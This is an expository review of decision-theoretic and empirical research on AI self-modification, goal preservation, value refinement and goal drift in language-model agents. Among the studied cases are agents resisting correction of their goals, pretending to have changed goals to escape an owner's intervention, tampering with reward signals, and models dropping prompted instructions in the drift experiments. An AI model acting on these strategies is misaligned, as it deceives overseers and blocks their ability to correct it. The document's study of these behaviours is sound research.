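Open-mindedness also hurts Alice when p is above 1/10. A normal predictor can foresee that if it drives at her, she will think of crazy drivers and swerve. So it drives at her, and she loses 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always be immune to this tactic and also follow the policy that is best by its revised beliefs. They prefer that the agent follow its revised beliefs, because an agent that stays immune by driving on will crash into the crazy predictors it now believes in. When a reader said that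 any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, they replied that the agent gives up none if value is calculated with the probabilities it thinks it should have started with.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also supports revision, but on the grounds that an agent with fixed early probabilities may never learn. Suppose the predictor returns every week with the same offer about the same digit of pi. If the agent was right to pay in the first week, then by the same calculation it should pay in every later week. After a hundred weeks it has paid 10,000 for a benefit it would receive only if that digit were different.

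This problem gets worse when the agent's early probabilities cover many possibilities, as a learner's must. Demski imagines an agent that initially assigns a 50% chance that it lives among lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such offers. If the reward is 10,000, then by the agent's early probabilities refusing is worth 5,000 and paying is worth half of 4,950, or 2,475. The agent therefore refuses on Earth, even once it is obvious that there are no lizards.

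One remedy Demski considers is for the agent to choose using the beliefs it would have had after taking in everything up to some past date, with that date advancing without limit. Given the weekly offer, this agent pays for a while and eventually stops. Demski does not claim that every rational agent must follow this rule, and raises a serious objection to it. Stopping is a mistake by the agent's original probabilities, so the early agent has a motive to rewrite itself into one that pays forever.

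Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would keep its own design (a tiling result), and that an agent which can see how poor its early probabilities are may well prefer a compromise. The objection also assumes that the agent should keep acting on those probabilities. Suppose people build an AI to act on their own prior but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and act on it, rather than average the two forever. Demski thinks an agent that is unsure which prior it should have is in a similar position. This is a good reason to allow some revision, but it doesn't determine how much. In the entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, the aim is still to allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

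An open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think this would require at least one of three conditions. Staying open-minded might take more computation, other agents might treat a closed-minded agent better (perhaps because they can simulate it more easily), or the agent might expect that staying open to new ideas would lead it to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse.

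## Why an agent would preserve its present goals

An agent that wants to rule out preferences it does not now endorse is following a more general argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from change. Omohundro, a computer scientist, called this a drive, meaning a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

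1. The agent ranks possible futures by its present utility function.
2. A successor with different goals would do less for that utility function.
3. The agent can foresee this when it considers the change.
4. Therefore it prefers a successor that keeps its present goals.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible against good players. If someone tried to make it want to play checkers too, it would resist, because the change would lead it to play less chess. This argument works even if the robot cares only about chess and not about its own goals, because its goals affect how much chess it will play.

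The first premise requires more than having a goal, because the agent's ranking must also cover what happens after its goals have changed.

### Three ways to score the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Tom Everitt and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem, and showed what goes wrong if the first or third premise is false. In their model of goal change, each action also selects the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. To value an action, the agent therefore needs to know which utility function to score the future by, and whose choices to expect in that future. There are three types of agent:

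- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future by the goals it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present goals, but expects to go on choosing as it does now even if it changes them.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its present goals, but expects its successor to act on the successor's goals.

In symbols, let u be the present utility function and u′ the next one, and let π and π′ be the policies that go with them. Let h be everything that has happened up to the next observation. Let γ be the discount factor for each step of delay, a number below 1. The three types value an action at the expected value of:

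- hedonistic: u′(h) + γV(π, h)
- ignorant: u(h) + γV(π, h)
- realistic: u(h) + γV(π′, h)

Here V is the value of everything that comes later, scored in the same way, if the policy in brackets makes the choices.

Suppose an agent collects stamps and scores one point for each. If it keeps this goal, it will collect 100. It could instead adopt a goal that awards 1,000 points for doing nothing, and then it would collect none.

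| Type of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the new goal | Choice | Stamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | New goal | 0 |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either | 100 or 0 |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Keep | 100 |

The hedonistic agent knows that it will have no stamps after adopting the new goal, but by then it won't want any. The ignorant agent wants stamps but wrongly expects to collect 100 whichever goal it has, so it has no reason to avoid the new goal and may adopt it by accident. Only the realistic agent satisfies all three of Omohundro's premises, and it compares collecting 100 stamps under its present goal with collecting none under the new one.

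The hedonistic agent's choice also depends on an arbitrary unit. If it scored 20 points for each stamp instead of one, it would want the same things, but keeping its goal would be worth 2,000 points and it would reject the new goal. The realistic agent doesn't have this problem, because it scores both futures by the same utility function.

In the formal model, every utility function assigns a value between 0 and 1 at each step, so a hedonistic agent can't choose a goal with ever larger values. Everitt and colleagues proved that it is still optimal for such an agent to adopt a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. They imagine a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it submit a command to change its utility function. A hedonistic agent would permanently set its utility to 1, while a realistic agent would leave the bug alone because a successor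 that valued every move equally would win fewer games.

Designers could build either of the faulty types by accident. If they treat the agent as separate from its world, as Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei is, it will typically be ignorant. A Mars rover of this type might drive into a rock that damages its computer, because it expects to steer just as well afterwards. If they build an agent to maximize whatever utility function it has at each step, it has an incentive to change its goals. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, such an agent would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its score, and could be hard to stop.

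### What the theorem adds

A realistic agent performs well by its original goals because those are what it maximizes. Everitt and colleagues call this nearly tautological. The theorem extends this result to the agent's successors, however many times it rewrites itself.

Let π₁ be the agent's first policy, πₜ the policy in use at step t, and h any situation that actually arises. Let Q₁ be the realistic value of an action by the agent's first utility function. If π₁ is optimal by this measure, then

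Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Every later policy picks an action as good, by the original goals, as the one the original policy would have picked.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the present policy chooses optimally by the original goals, and the agent considers a successor that would choose badly after some observation. Every observation in the model has some chance of occurring, so this successor is worth strictly less than the original policy, which is also available. The agent therefore picks a successor that chooses optimally, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's choice of the next one.

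A realistic agent can still change its code. It might adopt a faster program that does essentially the same things. The theorem guarantees good behaviour only in situations the agent actually encounters, so the agent might even adopt a program that would behave badly in situations its own choices rule out. For example, if the stamp collector will never board a ship, it has no reason to reject a successor that would throw its stamps overboard at sea.

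In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already proved a similar result for agents that foresee the effects of self-modification. Hibbard concluded that such an agent never changes its policy, but assumed that it makes a change only for a strict improvement, because otherwise the change isn't worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption matters. Without it, Hibbard's proof shows only that one of the agent's best policies never self-modifies, which is also true of an ignorant agent. For the ignorant stamp collector, keeping its goal and changing it tie at 100, so if it changed only for a strict improvement it would keep its goal, even though it has no idea how the new goal would affect it. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties.

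Hibbard argues that an agent can still improve its predictions, although the result about goals may seem to imply that it never would, like the chess player that keeps its 90% forecast. In Hibbard's account, the agent can't judge a better way of predicting by looking forward with its present one, and has to learn it from the record of what has happened. The agent can check its forecasts against that record, but it can't use the record to decide whether to want stamps.

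Preserving a goal doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue it as the designers intended. If the chess-playing agent's goal is to receive a high reward signal, it may keep that goal and tamper with the chess program to get the reward without winning. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't exclude this, because the agent has changed what it observes without changing its utility function.

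### How small imperfections can grow

The theorem also assumes that the agent always takes the best available action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak considered four kinds of slight imperfection and calculated the most an agent could lose from step t onwards.

| Imperfection | Largest loss from step t onwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
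| Its choices can be worse than the best by up to ε | ε/γ^(t−1), but at most 1/(1−γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 |
| Its probabilities are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 |
| It uses a discount factor γ below the correct one, γ* | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*) | 0.69 |

In the last formula, k is the delay, in steps, at which the agent gives a reward half its original weight. The examples use an ε of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, except that the impatient agent in the last row uses 0.89 when 0.9 is correct. Utility at each step is at most 1, so the most any of these agents can get is 10, and an agent that loses 10 has lost everything. The sizes of the losses can't be compared between rows, because an error of 0.01 in a probability is different from an error of 0.01 in total value,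 but only the loss in the first row grows with time.

The loss can grow along a chain of successors because of discounting. When the agent chooses its first successor, it multiplies a loss at step t by γ^(t−1), and it may accept any plan whose total discounted loss is no more than 0.01. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, losing everything from step 67 onwards counts as slightly less than 0.01, so the agent may accept a chain of successors that ends in complete failure.

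The same imperfection is much less dangerous in an agent that can't modify itself, because the agent judges each later decision by its original standard and never loses more than 0.01 in any situation. A self-modifying agent may give up the standard itself, like the chess player that accepted any successor with an even chance of winning.

In the other three rows, the agent chooses perfectly according to a slightly wrong utility function, set of beliefs or discount factor. It has no reason to accept a successor that does worse by those measures, so the original error persists but does not grow. If ε is zero, the loss in the first row is also zero, which recovers the theorem of Everitt and colleagues.

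Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. At a discount factor of 0.5, an agent with an ε of 0.01 could lose everything from step 9 onwards. If its designers care that much less about later steps, they have lost at most 0.01 by their own standard. But if they care about the distant future and added the discount only to make planning manageable, Tětek and colleagues argue that self-modification is a serious problem.

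Even the bound in the first row is only an average over what the agent might observe. Suppose some observation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at the first step. The agent could accept a successor that would lose everything after that observation, because the loss would be 9 and the average loss only 0.009, which is within the tolerance.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would decline in this way or this fast. In the model, people also cannot correct the agent. Tětek and colleagues think it is worth studying whether an agent that knew about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but they note that in their model the agent's reasoning about its imperfection would have the same imperfection.

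### Whether dropping a goal is a mistake

Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires even a perfect reasoner to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro's argument is supposed to work for almost any ends, so it can appeal only to means-rationality. But they argue that dropping a goal never makes an agent fail to take a required means to a goal it has. The agent can do everything the goal requires until it drops the goal, after which the goal is no longer its own.

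In one example, as a reader retells it, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. She paints all through the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. According to the timing argument, she was never irrational.

The reader replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she can see that it will be blue only if she keeps wanting it, so keeping the goal is one of the means to achieving it.

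Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your end, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian abandons her goal, she fails to achieve it only after she no longer has it. The reader answers that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, and Marian has already failed to take them on the first day.

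The reader's answer is convincing for any agent that satisfies Omohundro's first premise. The realistic stamp collector scores one future 100 and the other 0, and it chooses between them while it still wants stamps. The fact that it won't mind the loss later is no more relevant than the fact that it wouldn't mind after someone destroyed it. The timing argument works only if the agent has a different kind of goal, one that gives no weight to outcomes that occur after the agent has lost the goal. A collector with such a goal would be indifferent between the two futures, like the ignorant collector, even though it could foresee exactly what would happen.

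The idea of a goal seems to allow for agents like this. When Southan discussed the paper with readers, one objected that people don't usually call an aim a goal if it can be dropped so easily. Southan prefers to define a goal more broadly, as any end an agent intends to bring about, because a superintelligence might not care about things the way humans do. Another reader considered an agent that scores each moment by the goals it has at that moment. This is the hedonistic agent again, and it would want to switch immediately to goals that are very easy to achieve. Southan says the timing argument is not about hedonistic agents either, since dropping a goal need not satisfy anything.

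The two sides are closer than they first appear. Southan accepts that preserving a goal is usually rational, and does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, only claims that means-rationality permits them to. Southan also finds it plausible that people will build AI systems that prefer to keep their current preferences, but points out that this depends on how people build them. This restricts Omohundro's argument, which was supposed to apply to almost any advanced system.

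### When changing a goal serves it

The second premise, that a successor with other goals would do less for the present ones, is true in most ordinary cases but not all. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes the agent want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes it want to press the left one again. In ten turns the agent can press the left button five times if it lets its goal change after every press, but it can keep its original goal for good only by never pressing the left button.

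Gallow's broader aim is to test instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different ends will pursue the same means to them, such as survival, resources and the preservation of their goals. Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires and asks which choices become more likely. Gallow finds a general bias towards preserving desires, but none towards survival or acquiring resources.

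An earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, explains why with a two-stage choice. Suppose that an agent will choose between stamps and coins tomorrow, and that today it can change its desires so that it will prefer coins. If it now prefers stamps, it has a reason to keep its desires. If it now prefers coins, it will choose coins either way, so the change makes no difference. Random desires are equally likely to favour either, so the agent has a reason to keep its desires in half the cases and a reason to change them in none. According to Gallow, the bias towards keeping them remains in this example even if the agent may also care about what its desires are. In general, the strength of the bias depends on the decision the agent faces.

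Gallow also warns against inferring that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but most people sensibly don't try to become one. Likewise, an agent might have to give up more to protect a goal than it would gain. If the stamp collector faces a 10% risk that a fault will erase its goal, the risk reduces its expected collection by 10 stamps, so it would not give up 30 stamps to remove that risk.

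Omohundro also recognised exceptions, although he considered them rare. A system may accept a change to its goals when refusing would be even worse for its present goals. A very poor system might let a marketer pay it to add promoting the marketer's products to its goals. A defeated military system would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed, and a criminal one might adopt respect for the law to avoid prison.

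Suppose that the stamp collector's owner will dismantle it unless it also comes to value coins, and that it would collect 40 stamps and 60 coins if it valued both. A realistic agent accepts the change, because 40 stamps are better than none. If the owner could judge the agent only by its behaviour, the agent might do even better by pretending to have changed until the danger had passed.

This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions and never to its modifications. Hibbard likewise assumes that nothing in the environment can read the agent's program. Both assumptions exclude an owner who inspects the agent's goals and treats it accordingly, and the predictor who reads an agent's code before making an offer about a digit of pi. When others can see an agent's goals, those goals affect the world directly as well as through its actions,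 and the agent may gain by changing them. It still judges the change by its present utility function, so the first premise holds.

Without such a bargain, a realistic agent has a reason to resist people who want to correct its goals, even if they specified those goals wrongly. Everitt and colleagues count this as a drawback of the realistic design. Another drawback is that the agent may not want to learn better goals. Suppose the designers wanted the collector's utility function to change as it learned what its owner liked, and the collector expected a 50% chance of ending up wanting only coins. By its present utility function, continuing to learn is worth 50 stamps and stopping is worth 100, so it would rewrite itself to stop learning.

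The result is different if the agent's fixed goal is to bring its owner whatever the owner likes. Hibbard describes a similar proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and learns from its observations how much weight to give each one. Such an agent might have to choose between collecting 100 stamps and 100 coins without knowing which its owner prefers. It has a reason to keep learning, because finding out first would make it certain to choose correctly, compared with a 50% chance if it guessed. It can do this learning without changing its goal.

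## When further thinking changes the agent's values

The realistic stamp collector had a utility function that gave a number to every possible future. This fully specified its goal, so more thinking could improve only its plans. Suppose the collector instead starts with a few preferences between stamps, a rough idea of what a stamp is, and some rules about how to get stamps. It can then come to pursue something different just by thinking, even if nobody edits its code.

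### How thinking can change an aim

The collector may find that its preferences conflict. Suppose it prefers a rare stamp to a well-preserved one, the well-preserved one to a beautiful one, and the beautiful one to the rare one. A dealer could charge it a small fee for each of three swaps and leave it with the stamp it started with. Once the collector notices this, it has a reason to give up at least one of these preferences, but the preferences themselves don't determine which.

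Thinking can also change a concept that the goal depends on. The collector wants as many stamps as possible but has never considered whether a perfect forgery is a stamp. If it decides that only the design matters, it will print its own stamps instead of going to dealers.

The agent may also drop a rule that obstructs a plan. Suppose it has a rule against buying stolen stamps. After months of failing to find a stamp it wants, it reconsiders its plan and concludes that the rule was only there to prevent confiscation. That risk seems small, so it contacts a thief.

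A *correction* removes something that is a mistake by the agent's present standards, as when the collector breaks the cycle in its preferences. A *refinement* settles a question that its present values leave open, such as whether forgeries count. *Corruption* is a change that the present agent would reject even if it knew everything the successor knows, including how the change came about. Dropping the rule against stolen stamps may be a correction if the rule was only a precaution, but it is corruption if the collector objected to theft itself and forgot this while looking for a way around the rule.

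The agent can only partly tell in advance whether further thinking will improve its values or corrupt them. It can't examine a conclusion it hasn't reached, and a corrupted successor will approve of its own values as readily as an uncorrupted one would. But the agent may know something about the process that will lead to the conclusion, for example that it will be discussing one of its rules with a thief who profits if the agent abandons it.

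The agent can also ask whether the change has a predictable direction. Suppose the collector now counts a stolen stamp as 50 points worse than one acquired honestly, and expects an hour's thought to reduce this to 30. If it expects to find good reasons for the reduction, it should lower the figure now. If it doubts that good reasons exist, it expects the hour to corrupt its values, and should skip the hour or decide beforehand to ignore the result. This test misses any corruption whose direction the agent can't predict.

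### What it is worth to split an option

London and Mohseni's theorem about refining one's values starts with an agent that has considered its options only coarsely. It thinks further by splitting an option into more specific versions. Suppose the collector's best option is to spend the year on Victorian stamps, which it values at 60. It has never asked whether it prefers used stamps, which have postmarks, or unused ones. Without further thought, it will buy whichever turn up.

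Let A be the option, and let u₁ and u₂ be the values the agent would give to its two versions after thinking about them. Let q be the probability that doing A would mean doing the first version. The agent's expectations must satisfy what London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle:

U₀(A) = expected value of [q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]

The left side is the option's present value, and the right side is the value the agent expects to give the unsplit option later. So the agent must not expect, on average, to raise or lower its opinion of A. It must also think the two versions might later differ in value.

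If refining uses no resources, thinking first is then worth strictly more than acting at once. The better of two versions is worth at least as much as any average of them, and more if they differ. Suppose the collector is equally likely to buy either kind, and expects to end up valuing one at 80 and the other at 40, without knowing which. The average is 60, as the condition requires. After thinking, it will choose the kind it values at 80, so it expects to gain 20. Good's theorem guarantees only that free evidence won't cause an expected loss, because the evidence may not affect the choice. Here the agent splits the option it already prefers, so any difference it finds between the versions improves its choice. When refining uses resources, the agent should stop, as with any other computation, once the next split is worth less than the resources it would use.

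Splitting an option into more specific ones can also resolve a conflict between values without deciding how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Suppose the collector cares about both the size and the condition of its collection. Buying mixed lots scores 80 for size and 30 for condition, while buying single stamps scores 40 and 60. After looking more closely, the collector may find that mixed lots from estate sales score 85 and 65, which is better than single stamps on both values. London and Mohseni prove that such a discovery has some chance of happening if the agent's uncertainty allows for it, though the chance may be small.

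Two agents can benefit in the same way. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. They then realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. In the extreme case of the bargaining model, each side goes from getting half of what it wanted to getting all of it. London and Mohseni exclude games like chess, where the rules guarantee that one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players can't escape their conflict this way.

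### Where the condition fails

London and Mohseni conclude that an agent should treat its utility function as provisional and refine it before maximizing it. The changes they model only make existing commitments more precise, and they exclude experiences that transform what someone wants. Their conclusion therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the argument that an agent will protect its goals.

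When further thinking can change the agent's values, the theorem's condition can fail. The stamp collector that has a 50% chance of ending up wanting only coins values 100 stamps at 100 now, but expects to value them at 50 on average later, so the theorem gives it no reason to go on thinking.

The condition can also hold when thinking is useless. Suppose the collector will value whichever kind of stamp it thinks about last at 80, and the other at 40. The average is still 60, and the gain by the successor's values is still 20. By the present collector's values there is no gain, because it has no reason to believe either kind is better. The theorem measures the gain by the later values, so an agent that relies on it must trust those values individually as well as on average, which means the reflection principle must hold for them. A collector that thought half of each change in value was noise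 would put its later favourite at 70 and expect to gain 10.

### Present values, later values or both

An agent that doesn't fully trust its later values must decide how much they should count. Holding to its present values protects it from corruption and still permits some change. For example, the collector with cyclic preferences already has a reason to break the cycle, and it may already want a better idea of what a stamp is. But it may also suspect that some of its values rest on confusions, without knowing which ones.

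That suspicion is a reason to defer to an idealised later self, meaning the agent as it would be after as much careful, well-informed thinking as it could want. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what such a self would want the actual person to want. The proposal has to specify the actual person because the two selves are in different situations. An idealised collector that knew every stamp catalogue by heart would have no use for one, but it would want the actual collector to have one.

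Careful thinking can take many routes. The agent could consider the arguments in a different order, think alone or with others, or alter its own faculties along the way. The collector may come to see unused stamps as unfinished if it starts with the case for postmarks, or postmarks as damage if it starts with the case for perfect condition. When equally careful routes lead to different values, there is no single answer to what the agent would value after ideal reflection, and it has to choose a route by its present judgement. It can still defer to further thinking on some matters and not on others, for example by leaving the meaning of "stamp" open while keeping its rule against theft.

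Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should weigh both. On this view, someone judges each possible life by a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves in that life would value it. Leaving out the past for simplicity, suppose the collector can keep its goal and collect 100 stamps, or change its goal and collect 150 coins, which its later self would value at one point each. If its present values have weight w, the two options are worth:

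- keep the goal: 100w + 100(1 − w) = 100
- change the goal: 0w + 150(1 − w)

The collector should change if w, the weight on its present values, is below 1/3. An agent that puts all the weight on its present values is the realistic agent, and one that puts it all on its later values is the hedonistic agent. The weight is difficult to choose, and the average also depends on an arbitrary unit, as the hedonistic agent's choice did. If the later self gave two points for each coin, the collector should change whenever w is below 2/3.

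### Leaving the decision to a better-informed successor

Even an agent that gives its later values no weight may want to leave a decision to a successor with slightly different values, because the successor will know more. Suppose the collector must at some point choose a number that nobody can revise, such as the amount it will spend on stamps for the rest of its existence. Its loss is the squared distance between the number chosen and the number it would choose now if it knew all the facts.

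If the collector decides now, its expected loss is the variance of its estimate, which comes from its ignorance. If a successor decides, the expected loss is the successor's smaller variance plus the square of the value drift, meaning the distance by which changed values shift the choice. Let the variance be 10 now, 5 in a year and 0 in two years, and let values shift the choice by 2 each year in the same direction:

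| When the decision happens | Loss by present values | Loss by next year's values |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | (already past) |
| In one year | 5 + 2² = 9 | 5 |
| In two years | 0 + 4² = 16 | 0 + 2² = 4 |

The present collector would like its successor to decide in a year. But by then the successor will prefer to wait another year, because waiting will lose 4 and deciding will lose 5. If the present collector foresees this and can't prevent it, it will decide at once and lose 10. If it could bind its successor to a deadline, it would lose only 9.

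Steady drift does more damage than drift in random directions. If each year's shift were equally likely to go either way, the present collector would lose an average of 8 over two years of drift instead of 16, and it would be willing to wait both years.

### Stepping back from a failing plan

Most evidence on how thinking affects the aims of real AI systems comes from language models. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) worried that agents might drop a rule while revising a plan. They described a plan as a stack of goals, each adopted to serve the one above it. To do long tasks well, an agent has to notice when a goal isn't working and step back to a higher one. Ideally, it steps back to a level as soon as replanning from there would change what it does next. If the stack includes obeying its developers, and the agent would abandon that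 goal on reflection, then an agent with ideal timing will reconsider the goal and abandon it.

The researchers first tested whether models reconsider their approach at the right time. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that don't factor neatly, and told them to try factoring before using the quadratic formula. They interrupted the models' written reasoning at intervals to ask whether it was time to switch. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend switching shortly before it actually switched, roughly as the theory predicts, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The answers also varied considerably with the wording of the question.

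In another test, the two models stated preferences among sets of six cards from the game Dominion. GPT-4 had far fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not. A third test, a gambling game with three levers, showed no clear trend with capability.

Lucassen and colleagues took the first two results as preliminary evidence that more capable models are more likely to reason their way out of their alignment. This conclusion goes well beyond the data, which come from models now several generations old. The instructions called for switching to the formula, and removing a preference cycle is a correction. Neither test gave a model the chance to abandon a value its developers wanted it to keep.

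People are a partial counterexample to the theory, since they often drop failing tactics but rarely reconsider their life's aims. That may be because those aims seldom cause obvious failures. An agent working on very hard problems would fail more often and have more occasions to question its higher goals. Developers could try to train a model to give up tactics quickly and higher goals slowly, if they accept that it would sometimes get stuck.

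### Drift without reflection

An agent's aims can also shift over a long task without any sign that it has reconsidered them. In 2025, Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio (*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*). They used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives first) to tell each model either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. The available stocks served one goal or the other. News reports and emails then argued for the opposite goal, without ordering the model to adopt it.

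The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less a model invested in line with its goal than it did without this pressure. They ran each test 20 times. When the prompt only stated the goal, the models meant to pursue profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those meant to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. An explicit instruction to ignore the other goal reduced these scores significantly.

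In a harder test, the models were instructed to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made new investments that counted as drift in 240 runs. But after 64 steps, under pressure, it failed to sell many of its old stocks and scored 0.72 on a separate measure of inaction.

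Arike and colleagues found signs that this behaviour, which looks like an agent coming to value a means for its own sake, has a simpler cause. The models seemed to continue whatever pattern their record contained. Drift was mostly much lower when the researchers replaced the profit phase with one endlessly repeated token, so length alone did not explain it. The more of the model's earlier replies they replaced with nonsense, the worse its later behaviour became. The idea that the models continue patterns remains tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

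*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. Under pressure alone, none of them drifted beyond minor fluctuations in 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Models that reason before acting resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently. GPT-5-mini needed a prompt specifying that the goal also applied to stocks it already held, so some apparent drift may be a misunderstanding of the task.

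One of their experiments gives fairly direct evidence about the effect of thinking. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions and left the rest of its record in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit when it acted without reasoning first, but usually adopted the new goal with thinking enabled. Thinking helped it follow its current instructions instead of continuing its past behaviour. The effect was not general, since thinking helped Gemini but not Claude in one of the takeover tests.

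A model that abandons a goal from its prompt may be returning to values it acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and an instruction that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. GPT-5 mini drifted little when the instruction put security first, but when it put speed above security checks, the model was violating it in all ten runs by step 9. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in a less reassuring direction, giving up an instruction to protect privacy when the comments argued for more useful data.

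But comments can be evidence as well as pressure. One warned that outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem, which might lead a sensible programmer to depart from an instruction. The experiment doesn't distinguish a model that responds to a good reason from one that gives in to repetition.

### Restoring an earlier self-description

An agent that edits a description of itself comes closer to self-modification. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether undoing such an edit restores the old behaviour. The agent, which ran on gpt-4.1-mini, began with a description that emphasized careful reasoning and awareness of uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that emphasized quick decisions and few caveats, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model rated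 the agent's answers to five difficult tasks for how strongly they showed the decisive style:

| Description | Memories | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The share of the shift that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. So an agent that saves a copy of its old instructions may also need to save its old memories. But these memories recorded what users wanted, and the agent may simply have been trying to please those users.

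Tallam then ran a pilot with 240 replies from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 50 unrelated technical questions and answers as the memories. This time Tallam measured how far the meaning of each reply had moved from the original agent's reply to the same task. For GPT-4o mini, the average distance was 0.153 after the edit alone and 0.149 after the restoration with memories kept. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 0.130 and 0.145. The restoration seems to have achieved almost nothing, but Tallam points out that any extra text in the prompt might move the replies this far. The pilot could not rule this out because it had no condition that restored the description and also cleared the memories.

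### What a prompt can reveal about reflection

The values a model states can remain stable while its behaviour changes. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly revised their own prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, from the first revision to beyond the hundredth, and no model adopted values oriented towards deception or harm. The experiment did not measure whether the models acted on these stated values. GPT-4o kept the same value words through more than 100 revisions, but a blind judge could not tell those revisions from the versions before them, so its stated values may have stayed stable partly because it changed very little.

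Stability also depends on the topic. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares ten models' value preferences in short answers and long arguments, and finds them more consistent on everyday moral dilemmas than on contentious public issues. To isolate the effect of reasoning, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares the values a model expresses when it answers directly with those it expresses when told to think step by step. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) adds a comparison with the model's own stated priorities. The model rates ten values for a given situation, advises a user immediately, and then advises the user again after four steps of written reasoning.

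Comparisons like these can show that reasoning changes a model's answers, and in which direction, but not whether the change is a correction, a refinement or corruption. That depends on what the model would have accepted beforehand, given the information it has now. If a model's advice becomes less cautious after reasoning, the reasoning may have removed pointless caution, or it may have led the model to drop a warning it should have given.

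A researcher could get closer by asking the model in advance which considerations would justify a change, then supplying them in some runs and omitting them in others. If the advice changes either way, the considerations did not cause the change. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length would show whether extra text alone has the effect, and reordering the arguments would show whether their order affects the result. These tests would still cover only one model in one conversation. A model that drops a goal it recently received in a prompt may keep one from its training, and the reasoning it writes out may not be the reasoning that produced its answer.

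## Accepting a change only with a proof or a test

An agent that is unsure what a rewrite would do to it can require evidence that the new code will work better before running it. The strictest kind of evidence is a mathematical proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who used formulas that refer to themselves in a 1931 paper.

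### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world and could be an ordinary chess program. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the whole machine, including the searcher itself.

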